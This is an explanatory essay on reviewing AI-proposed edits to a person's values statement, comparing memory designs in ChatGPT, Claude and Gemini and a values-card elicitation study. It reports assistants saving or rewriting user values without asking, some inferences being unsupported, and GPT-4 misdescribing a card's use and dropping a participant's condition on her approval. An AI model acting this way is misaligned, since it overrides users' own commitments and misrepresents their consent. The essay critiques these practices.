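# Provenance and Review of Machine-Proposed Edits to a Person's Stated Values

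## What it means for a machine to edit a person's statement of values

A values statement is a written description of what a person cares about, which a machine or another person may act on. People have long written such statements for trustees, doctors and heirs, and AI assistants now write them too. An assistant infers what matters to a user from their conversations, then drafts a new line or rewrites an old one. The change is a proposed edit until it takes effect. The provenance of a piece of text is the record of who or what drafted it, from what evidence, when, and who accepted it. Few researchers have tested how well people review edits of this kind, so much of what follows draws on related practices.

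### Why anyone keeps a values statement

An agent that negotiates, filters or decides for someone needs some description of that person. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a "personal advocate", a "fiduciary extension of yourself" that would bargain with other people's agents over conflicts too small to be worth a lawyer or a town meeting. It would record that its user tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and would agree to a shared car ride only if the detour added less than ten minutes. For the parent of a child with asthma, it would quote diesel trucks a higher price for entering the street. Krier wants the advocate's description of its user to change as the user changes, and wants the user to control it. Krier concedes that "the hardest part" is showing that an agent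 really is aligned with its user.

Others have similar plans. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that continuously align to their users' preferences. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) goes further and proposes a model trained on one person's emails, chats and writings until it can emulate that person's values. It would screen messages for scams, oversee other agents, and send its user only a few hard questions a day. Most of what it learned would be stored in its weights, where nobody can read it, but Branwen's prototype may also keep a readable profile called PRINCIPAL.md. Branwen suggests that one measure of a good question is how many characters its answer changes in that file. The plan allows value drift if it is slow and subtle enough not to matter much within a lifetime, although users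 are also least likely to notice changes of that kind.

Software already acts on written statements of a person's values. In the experiments in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a model receives a profile that uses questionnaire scores to sort a person's values into bands, from "Strongly prioritizes" down to "Much lower priority". Under one version of the instructions, the model must keep its advice consistent with the profile without naming the values in its answer. A user who gets odd advice from such a system would have trouble tracing it to the line in the profile that caused it.

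### One sentence and its replacement

Ines, an invented user, has written in her values statement, "I keep Sundays for my family, whatever the work." Over some months, she talks with her assistant twelve times while working on a Sunday. The assistant then proposes changing the statement to "I try to protect family time but stay flexible when work needs it."

The new sentence changes the instruction, though it sounds like a gentler version of the old one. It replaces "keep" with "try to protect" and mentions only "family time", not Sundays. An agent that follows the original declines a Sunday meeting, but one that follows the replacement can accept as soon as someone marks the invitation urgent, because "when work needs it" leaves the judgement to whoever makes the request on behalf of work.

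The twelve conversations do not contain enough information to determine whether Ines should accept the edit. It may be a correction, if she wrote the sentence years ago, has worked most Sundays since, and would agree that it never described her. It may record a real change of mind, if her children have grown up or she has taken a job she loves. Or she may still hold the rule and regret the Sundays she broke it, in which case the edit weakens the rule but is presented as a clarification.

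The last possibility matters because some people write down a commitment to be held to it. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* sketches software that flags when its user may be about to do something they could seriously regret. The old sentence would give such a tool grounds to stop Ines when she opens her work calendar on a Saturday night, but the new one would give it almost none.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) helps explain why the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, it describes preferences as layered: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, all active at once and sometimes in conflict. When Ines works on a Sunday, the assistant learns mostly about her wants and goals under that week's pressures, whereas her sentence states a commitment.

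### The five stages of an edit

Every proposed edit passes through five stages: evidence, draft, presentation, decision and record. Each stage can fail separately, and doing a later stage well does not always fix a failure in an earlier one.

The evidence about Ines is lopsided because she talks to the assistant when she works and has no reason to open it at the park with her children. Even if the twelve conversations span a whole year, at least forty other Sundays have left no trace, and she may have kept every one of them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) ran into this problem with real users in *AI and My Values*. They had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month, then had a language model answer a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf. It matched people's own answers exactly about 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, about 64% of the time. One participant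 said that if she kept talking about her job, the system's impression of her would be all about her job. The model concluded from another participant's cheap kebab lunch that he cared little for wealth. A third rated her care for nature at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because it scored her conduct rather than her values. She thought the gap was fair, since she did care about nature but did little about it.

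Even when there is plenty of behaviour to observe, it is hard to interpret. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI responses with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who prioritised an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. They did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture the same attribute. Whether people's ratings matched their stated priorities therefore depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. Preferences among chatbot answers differ greatly from family commitments, but an assistant that judges those commitments by counting the Sundays a person works is also relying on a measure that nobody has checked.

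Drafting can add errors, because the new wording can claim more than the evidence supports or be vaguer than the original. Ines can check her original sentence against a calendar, but she could hardly ever show the replacement to be false. Chen and colleagues give some reason to prefer specific statements. In their study, participants' concrete requests for shorter or longer answers tracked how they weighted length in their ratings, while their broad priorities did not. A draft can also sound right and be wrong. One man in the study by Yun and colleagues had rated his wish for power over others at 2. The model gave him 5 and justified it in a style he recognised as his own, but he rejected the score.

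At presentation, the assistant chooses what Ines sees. It might show her only the new sentence, or a diff, which marks the words a change adds and removes. It might attach the twelve conversations or a one-line reason, and it might label the whole proposal "clarification". Reasons can persuade people against their own earlier answer. In Yun and colleagues' study, the model scored one participant at 2 on wanting a secure and stable country, where he had scored himself at 5. The rationale was that he did not really think about it. The subject had never come up in the chats, but he accepted the rationale after reading it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

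Ines then accepts, rejects, rewrites or ignores the proposal. She may accept it without reading it. The software may treat her silence as consent, or give her no way to answer that the proposal is true of her spring but not of what she wants. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists on AI agents in markets, describes users as trading decision quality against saved effort, which is a reason to expect hasty review. A person who adopted an agent to save effort will be reluctant to put that effort into checking the agent's notes.

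If the record of an edit holds only the new sentence, Ines will probably not be able to reconstruct the rest from memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to produce ideas and then one-sentence elaborations, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say whether each idea and elaboration had come from them or the chatbot. They were least accurate on mixed work. When the idea was the person's own and the chatbot had helped with the elaboration, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source (right answers relative to wrong ones) were 86% lower than for work done entirely alone. People also overrated their own accuracy. An edited values statement is mixed work almost by definition, because it combines Ines's thought with the assistant's phrasing, so someone has to record who wrote what when the edit happens.

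A poor record can also change what the software does next. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommendation system that infers a plain-language profile of each user's interests and gives the user's explicit edits lasting precedence over its own inferences. That rule is sensible, but it depends on the system knowing which edits are the user's. If a system like this recorded an accepted machine draft as an explicit edit by Ines, the machine's inference would get the precedence meant for her own words. Branwen's preferred data structure, a log that only grows, would at least keep the earlier sentence and the exchange that replaced it.

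### Authorship, endorsement and the whole document

Three questions about an edit are easy to confuse: who wrote the words, whether the person endorses them, and what the whole document now means.

Provenance shows only who wrote a line. Ines might type a sentence she doesn't believe to please a manager who will see it. She might also find that a machine's sentence puts her view better than she ever has. In a blind comparison by Yun and colleagues, 5 of 20 participants thought the value chart inferred by the model represented them better than the chart from their own questionnaire, and some of them realised that they had misread the questions. A line written by a machine deserves closer review, but its authorship alone doesn't justify deleting it.

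Endorsement is the person's actual agreement with the text after understanding it. Approval is the recorded act of accepting an edit, such as a click or a signature. Software can store approval but has no direct access to endorsement, and either can occur without the other. Ines can click "accept" between two meetings without agreeing with the edit, or agree with an edit she never gets round to accepting. Approval is evidence of endorsement, and its strength depends on what she saw, how long she looked, and whether refusing was as easy as accepting.

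No single approval covers the whole document. Suppose Ines's statement also contains the line "I don't let my team down when a deadline is close." Her old Sunday rule limited that line, but the new sentence doesn't, so an agent that reads both will book the Sunday. She could sincerely endorse each sentence and still be dismayed by their combined effect. Similarly, a long series of edits, each small enough to accept, can greatly change a document, which is called cumulative drift.

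### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act names this bias and requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Rubber-stamping is approving something without examining it. The two often occur together, but the man who talked himself out of caring about national stability shows the difference. He deferred to the machine, but he was not rubber-stamping, because he had read the rationale and thought about it.

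Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out a practical test for rubber-stamping in *Meaningful human involvement* (2026). The regulator asks whether a human can really influence a decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its example, a hiring manager uses software that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human makes the final click.

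The test concerns decisions about job applicants, but it also applies to values statements. Ines has clear authority over what she values, and nobody else is more competent to judge, so of the things the regulator looks for, attention is the most likely to be missing. The hiring case suggests it will be missing for items the machine has already marked as unimportant, such as an edit labelled "minor rewording", which is the equivalent of a red candidate.

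### Why values are harder to review than facts

If the assistant notes that Ines lives in Porto when she lives in Braga, she can see the mistake, and so can anyone who has her address. The Sunday sentence cannot be checked against any outside source. Her calendar shows what she did, and her husband can report what she used to say, but neither establishes what she values. Only Ines can judge that, and the proposed wording may be influencing her as she reads it.

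Psychologists have a strong version of this worry. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of research and reported a growing view that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than simply revealing ones they already had. The evidence comes partly from preference reversals, in which people answer differently when asked in two ways that should be equivalent. For example, they may rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when putting a price on each. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the probabilities are identical. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) found the same kind of reversal in judgments of how ethical treatments were, and concluded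 that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot.

Ines likely has values before her assistant asks about them. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely say most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences in areas that are new to them and develop steadier ones with experience. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that life values are typically stable, with fundamental change taking years. Whether Ines cares about her family is therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of a prompt, but the wording can much more easily affect how she ranks family against a deadline on a particular Sunday, which is what the edit rewrites.

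Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation." When the assistant shows Ines a finished sentence and asks whether it is more accurate, the question may produce some of the agreement that the assistant then records. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their recorded opinion, suggest that this effect can be large.

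Even if people make up preferences when asked, an edit to their stated values can still be wrong. If the assistant's wording were as good as any other, any manipulation that worked would be excused. A person may construct a preference with the relevant facts in view and still stand by it next month, or may adopt one only because the assistant worded it persuasively. Kanwal and Tran therefore ask whether the path by which a preference changed is coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Those standards are hard to measure, but they distinguish the two cases.

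They also bear on the order of steps in a review. Yun and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to explanations. The machine would show the reasons against its inference beside the reasons for it, how uncertain it is, and the chat snippets it rests on. In some cases it would also ask for the user's view before giving its own. They have not tested these measures. Under the last one, Ines would write down what Sundays are to her now before she sees the assistant's sentence.

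## ChatGPT's memory: a profile the assistant writes and the user may correct

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, writes a description of its user from their conversations and starts using it, leaving the user to correct it later. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini do much the same. These descriptions, which the companies call "memory", are the closest thing in wide use to a values statement that a machine edits, although they also hold plain facts such as a home town or an allergy.

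OpenAI has released three designs since 2024, and each has moved more of the writing from the user to the software.

### Saved memories, April 2024

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or "let it pick up details itself". In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish but doesn't ask ChatGPT to save this. When the parent later wants help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

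Either the user or ChatGPT could start an edit, and ChatGPT did not ask before making one but told the user afterwards. From September 2024, after feedback from the test, it displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, with a link to the full list of entries. The user could delete any entry.

Suppose Ines mentioned that she would finish her slides on Sunday, and ChatGPT added "User often works on Sundays". She could see the notice, read the entry and remove it within a minute. If she missed the notice, the entry would stay in force until she next opened the list.

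The list showed Ines little about where an entry came from. OpenAI explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", and deleting a chat left its memories in place. A year later, she would have had to guess which remark had led to the entry about Sundays. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the controls for saved memories can now include version history, depending on the user's plan and platform.

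### Dreaming over past chats, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that goes through a user's past chats and draws conclusions from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post reviewing all three designs, compares the older system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The new process was meant to catch what people mention in passing.

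Under this design, the software started the edits without asking. It could combine remarks from many conversations, so users often could not trace an edit to a single message. The settings page had a switch for chat history but listed only saved memories. Users could ask ChatGPT what it had gathered from old chats.

Users had only coarse ways to undo what ChatGPT had derived from their chats. They could delete the chats, tell ChatGPT that it had something wrong, or switch off its use of chat history. When a user switches that off, OpenAI schedules the information derived from those chats for deletion within 30 days. Users who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out by default.

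Saved memories continued alongside dreaming, so a user now had two records, and deleting something from one did not remove it from the other. If Ines deleted "User often works on Sundays" from her saved memories, the background process could still infer it again from the chats in which she worked on Sundays.

### A summary that keeps changing, June 2026

The current design bases memory on dreaming instead of using it to supplement the list. OpenAI released the design first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts. The software continually revises its memories, even when the user has said nothing new. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

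ChatGPT does not ask before it makes such changes, but the user can read a memory summary page that gives an overview of their work, hobbies, travel interests and so on. The user can type in a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source. "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the summary shows and switches the feature off, but keeps the old chats. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may derive new memories from those chats.

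OpenAI describes the summary as "a high-level view" that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Ines could read the whole summary, object to nothing, and still get advice based on an inference about her Sundays that the summary omits.

A second display, called Sources, can appear below an answer and show the chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped to personalise it. OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Because Sources explains only answers, Ines might learn from it why ChatGPT proposed a Sunday meeting, but not when or why the summary began to call her flexible.

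Version history would show her that, but OpenAI lists it as a control for saved memories, not for the summary. Some users can switch back to the list of saved memories, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

OpenAI does not promise, in its announcement or on its help page, that a user's edits will take priority over later inferences, as they do in the CLEAR recommendation system. Ines therefore cannot tell whether a sentence she corrects today will keep her wording after the next revision. To remove a detail entirely, she has to look for it in the summary, the saved memories, her regular and archived chats, her uploaded files and any connected apps.

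OpenAI judges the new system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current, and it reports improvements on all three. The tests measure ChatGPT's answers, such as whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. OpenAI reports no test in which users judged whether the summary described them fairly, the test that matters most for a values statement.

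### What 2,050 saved entries contained

The best evidence of what ChatGPT has written about people comes from the first design. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each requested a copy of their ChatGPT history under European data protection law, which lets people obtain the data a company holds on them, and donated it to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Of the 80 accounts, 65 contained memory entries, 2,050 in all.

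The researchers found the entries by looking for the output of "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT used to store saved memories. Their results therefore describe the saved list, not the 2026 summary.

Their best-known finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries on its own initiative. They searched the user's message just before each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget", and only 84 messages, or 4%, matched. The 96% is therefore the share of entries with no detected request. Keyword matching would miss "keep in mind that I don't eat meat" and would wrongly count "I can't remember the name of that film". The paper's example terms are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages.

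Even if the matching had caught only one real request in five, ChatGPT would still have started about 80% of the entries. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as dependent on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues reproduce one case in which ChatGPT saved a memory after a user wrote, "I prefer work life balance." This is a small statement of values, and the user may have had no idea that ChatGPT would keep it as a lasting one.

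The entries often went beyond facts. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. It found at least one in 52% of entries. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's about 93% of the time. Desires, defined to include preferences, aspirations and goals, were by far the most common and appeared in nearly two-fifths of all 2,050 entries. One entry recorded that a user wanted "to focus on improving self-regulation", and another recorded a fear of failure, especially over big career decisions. ChatGPT had therefore already stored a partial account of what many users cared about, though few of them had asked for one.

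On accuracy, the paper reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context", but the figure is the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history. It doesn't account for word order. "I keep Sundays for my work, whatever the family" would score 100% because it uses only words from Ines's original sentence.

The history used for the 84% also includes memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, so some of the overlap comes from ChatGPT repeating itself. The overlap fell to 63% when the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they compared them only with the message that triggered the entry.

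In a more informative test from the same study, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated low because they drew on an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see. Other low ratings identified real leaps, as when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is probably right, and it would do little harm if it were wrong. But an assistant that inferred preferences from requests in the same way would conclude from Ines's Sunday slides that she likes working on Sundays.

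A person may not endorse an entry even if it repeats their exact words, because people complain, joke, and try out ideas when they talk to a chatbot.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in almost the opposite direction to OpenAI. Claude used to condense a person's chats into a single summary, refreshed every 24 hours, and some enterprise customers still have that version. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would instead add separate topics to memory during a conversation.

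Claude saves these topics when the user tells it to or on its own, for most subjects without asking first. Every topic appears in the settings as a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic tells users that this list contains everything Claude remembers, whereas OpenAI warns that its summary leaves things out.

By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. A user can opt in, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something on such a topic. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that Claude will not save a sensitive topic if the user's mobile app is too old to show the notice. This is closer to prior approval than anything else in the three products, but the user approves only a category in advance and sees the wording after Claude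 has saved it. The categories are also based on privacy, which is an imperfect guide to values. Ines's rule about Sundays, for example, would probably count as sensitive only if she kept them for church.

Resetting Claude's memory permanently deletes all of it. On business accounts, turning memory off for the organisation also deletes every member's entries at once, and an owner can do this. The organisation's audit log does not record the edits that members make to their own memories. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the synthesis, but under the new design the memories it produced remain until the user deletes them separately.

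Google's equivalent is a few weeks old. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts what Gemini has gathered into categories such as relationships, work and preferences. Users can edit the details directly and view a history of changes. *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the feature as a response to complaints that people could not edit or delete individual memories. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also got it to work on a free account elsewhere.

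Gemini writes the summary from chats and connected apps, and users can add to it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) names consent as the legal basis for the Memory feature under EU and UK law. That consent covers the feature as a whole, so users agree to let Gemini draw conclusions about them before they have seen any of those conclusions.

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, told Gemini to "Remove the fact that I have two cats". A pop-up confirmed the change, and Gemini could no longer state how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats. That would annoy anyone deleting a secret, but for a values statement, a trace of what the person removed is useful because it can stop the software from proposing the same line again.

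Ellis had told Gemini about the cats in Afrikaans, and the summary recorded them in English, the only language it supports so far. A simple fact about two cats translates well enough, but if Ines told Gemini about her Sundays in Portuguese, she would have to judge an English version of a sentence whose exact force matters.

Google may soon separate what users asked Gemini to remember from what Gemini inferred. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes an unfinished "Remembered items" section found in the app, meant for text and images that users explicitly told Gemini to remember. Such a list would give each item a basic provenance by showing that the user asked Gemini to keep it.

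| Design | Who starts an edit | Does the software ask first? | What the user sees | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories (2024) | ChatGPT or the user | No | A list of entries, and a notice after each save | Single entries; version history on some plans |
| ChatGPT chat history (2025) | ChatGPT, in the background | No | No list; the user can ask ChatGPT | Whole chats, or the whole feature |
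| ChatGPT memory summary (2026) | ChatGPT, continually; the user can correct it | No | An overview that may omit things; Sources under some answers | Passages of the summary, though the source chats remain |
| Claude topics (2026) | Claude or the user | Only for sensitive categories, through an opt-in | Every topic file; a notice after each sensitive save | Single topics; a full reset is permanent |
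| Gemini memory summary (2026) | Gemini or the user | Only through consent to the whole feature | A summary by category, and a history of changes | Single details |

### The argument over stale lists

OpenAI abandoned the list mainly because lists go out of date. In a demonstration in its post, a user who has returned home to California from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore because its memory is out of date. The user could have prevented this by deleting the entry about the trip, but few people will remember to do that for every trip, job and birthday party over several years. OpenAI wants software to keep the memory current instead.

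The donated accounts give this argument some support. Dash and colleagues detected an explicit request from only 25 people. If ChatGPT had saved only what users asked it to save, the other 40 people with entries would, by that count, have had none. Some of them might have asked more often if ChatGPT had saved less on its own, but a memory that relies on users to make requests will probably hold little.

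On OpenAI's forum, Deltarune argues in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that a summary that includes inferences cannot preserve details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries the user chose to store. Another user had saved working rules, such as an instruction to patch drafts instead of rewriting them, and now can't tell which rules ChatGPT still has. A third fears that a detailed record of stock, certification and prices will shrink to "the user works in jewelry". Users in the thread ask for version history and a way to pin exact entries so that the software cannot merge or rewrite them.

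These posts come from a handful of heavy users with a grievance, and they don't show how often the summary is wrong. The users also overstate how much of the old list they had asked for. Deltarune describes saved memories as information that "the user intentionally stores", yet nearly all the entries in the donated accounts appeared without a detected request. But the users are right that the list gave them separate items with fixed wording, which they could check one at a time whoever had written them. OpenAI's help page also supports what they say about omissions and version history.

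Someone signing as "Mark G." replies in the thread that the summary is not intended to replace saved memories. The "legacy" label suggests otherwise, and one poster asks OpenAI to clarify what it means.

The staleness argument is also much stronger for some lines than for others. A trip has an end date, after which software can correct the tense without learning anything new about the traveller. A commitment such as "I keep Sundays for my family" has no set end date, and it can matter a great deal without coming up in conversation, so silence about it is no sign that it has lapsed. One of the forum posters makes a similar request about facts that are "dormant but still important".

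Values statements become outdated, and the assistant should ask the person about an old commitment before changing it. Revising it in the background could erase a rule that Ines still holds, and repeated rewriting can lose content even when every version looks reasonable.

In the meantime, the safest place in ChatGPT for a sentence like hers is probably custom instructions, a separate setting where the user writes guidance directly. Gemini has a similar feature, and Google keeps those instructions until the user deletes them. One poster in the forum thread complains that ChatGPT's custom instructions allow too little text, but a rule about Sundays would fit.

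### Correcting afterwards and approving beforehand

Correction after the fact lets the machine's new text take effect at once and stay in force until the user objects, while prior approval keeps the old text in force until the user accepts the new one. The results differ when the user does nothing, which will often happen with a page several taps deep in the settings. If Ines did nothing, she would have "flexible when work needs it" under the first rule and her own sentence under the second.

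Correction works best when errors are easy to notice. Someone who gets restaurant tips for the wrong continent knows at once that something is wrong and has a reason to look for the cause. An error about values may be harder to notice. If ChatGPT came to treat Ines as flexible, it would help her plan a working Sunday without mentioning her family. To correct the error, she would have to notice that ChatGPT had failed to object, and she might never do so because the advice would suit what she wanted that evening.

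The two rules also leave different evidence. When a person accepts a change, the software can record what it showed them and when they agreed. The person may have clicked carelessly, but the record is about that specific edit. When a line has not been corrected, the user may have read it and agreed, read it and not cared, or never seen it. Software that treats an untouched profile as endorsed cannot distinguish these cases.

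But prior approval delays useful updates, and people pay less attention as requests pile up. Judging by the donated accounts, the burden might have been bearable under the saved list. These accounts had at least 90 days of use and averaged about 32 entries, only about half of which touched on what the person felt, wanted or believed. A request for approval every week or two would be a small burden for someone who talks to a chatbot daily.

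The 2026 summary would be harder to handle this way. A saved memory is a single item, so the software can hold it back and ask the user about it. The summary changes continually, so there is no natural point at which to ask, and OpenAI would first have to split the revisions into separate proposals that the user could accept or refuse.

The software could keep changing "You're going to Singapore" to "You went" without asking the user, and hold back only the edits that alter what a person wants or has committed to. Anthropic already sorts memories by subject before deciding whether Claude may save them. Sorting them by how much they would change later advice is harder, because a model would have to detect that "stay flexible when work needs it" is more than a rewording.

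## Values cards: a chatbot drafts the statement and the person endorses it

Moral Graph Elicitation is a process from a research group called the Meaning Alignment Institute. A chatbot interviews someone about a hard moral question, a language model turns the answers into a short "values card", and the person says whether the card is right before anyone uses it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by contrast, mostly write about a person first and leave the person to object later. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried Moral Graph Elicitation with 500 Americans.

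Unlike a personal assistant's notes on one user, many people's values cards are meant to be combined into a guide for training a model that everyone uses, so a card ends up shaping how software treats strangers. But Ines would go through the same drafting and approval if her assistant interviewed her about Sundays, and few other studies have shown so many people machine-drafted statements of their own values.

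### From interview to card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is picking a restaurant where they can catch up with a close friend. They want a place that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second wish expresses a value, because they cherish intimacy beyond the choice of restaurant.

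A values card lists criteria of this kind as things to pay attention to when choosing. The researchers prefer lists to single words because two people who both value "honesty" may pay attention to different things. One may check the strength of the evidence before making a claim, and the other may notice whether the words feel true to who they are.

Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People often answer with a rule or a slogan, so GPT-4 had instructions to ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. A further prompt turned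 the answers into a card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of what ChatGPT should consider, and the participant could ask for changes. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with slogans like "Abortion is murder".

This method would change Ines's statement even if the chatbot understood her perfectly. "I keep Sundays for my family, whatever the work" is a rule, and the chatbot is meant to find the reasons behind rules. It would ask what Sundays are for, and the resulting card might be about giving her children her whole attention. That may be closer to her reasons, but an agent reading the card couldn't tell that it should decline a meeting at ten on Sunday morning. And if she wrote the rule to hold herself to it, she would need the specific commitment that the card leaves out.

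The remaining steps compare cards across people. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants vote on whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary, because it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. In one story, the narrator lives by discipline and feels exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy and happily reads about it for hours. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a better route to growth.

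When a majority call a move from one card to another wise, the software links the two cards. The resulting moral graph had 85 cards and 100 links. The software then ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm devised for web pages, so that a vote for one card also helps any card judged wiser than it. One card, "Informed Autonomy", came up most often among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly.

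GPT-4 writes these stories to make each move look like growth, so the votes may partly measure how well it writes. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could check by having GPT-4 also write the reverse story, in which a scattered enthusiast discovers discipline, and seeing whether readers call that wise too.

### A card called "Religious Adherence"

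Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The participant, a Christian, first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When GPT-4 asked about her own life, she recalled that in college she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. After several more questions, GPT-4 produced the card shown here beside what she had told it.

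| The card | What the participant had said |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." | Reading the Bible keeps her and "other Christians" on the right path. |
| "SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" | When people don't know what to do, the Bible tells them. |
| "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" | She mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing. She had felt scared and worried, and agreed that the Bible made her more confident. |
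| "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" | GPT-4 brought up aligning actions with religion in its first reply. She later agreed that the Bible helped her be more aligned in her values. |
| "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" | She regretted that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. |

The card omits her remark that she now thinks about how others would feel and not only about herself. That remark is probably closer than anything else she told the chatbot to what the researchers mean by a value.

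When GPT-4 asked whether the card was accurate, she answered "Yes exactly", but only if the person was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it stood. She said no. GPT-4 then asked whether she was satisfied with it for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, but the card in the paper doesn't include that condition.

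So she approved something, but not this text for this use. GPT-4 had also misdescribed the use, since the process is meant to build a guide for a model that talks to everyone. Logging the exchange as an acceptance would lose the condition she attached to her "yes". A better record would keep her last answer in her own words beside the card and mark the card as disputed. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happens, although the researchers cite this one as a success in getting past a slogan.

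The interview at least brought out her objection. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to turn people's statements into principles for a model, and none of its four steps returns to the person for approval. In the paper's example, someone wants an AI that is friendly, avoids vile or unethical responses, remembers what they like, and is always respectful. The model's rewritten list covers the first three requests but omits respect, which the person would probably have noticed in seconds if shown the list.

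### What 89% agreement proves

In the trial of values cards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the moral graph was fair. The researchers used five-point scales and counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. To judge fairness, participants saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and rated whether their card's position was fair. Elsewhere the paper describes the 89% as people who endorse the wiser card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result.

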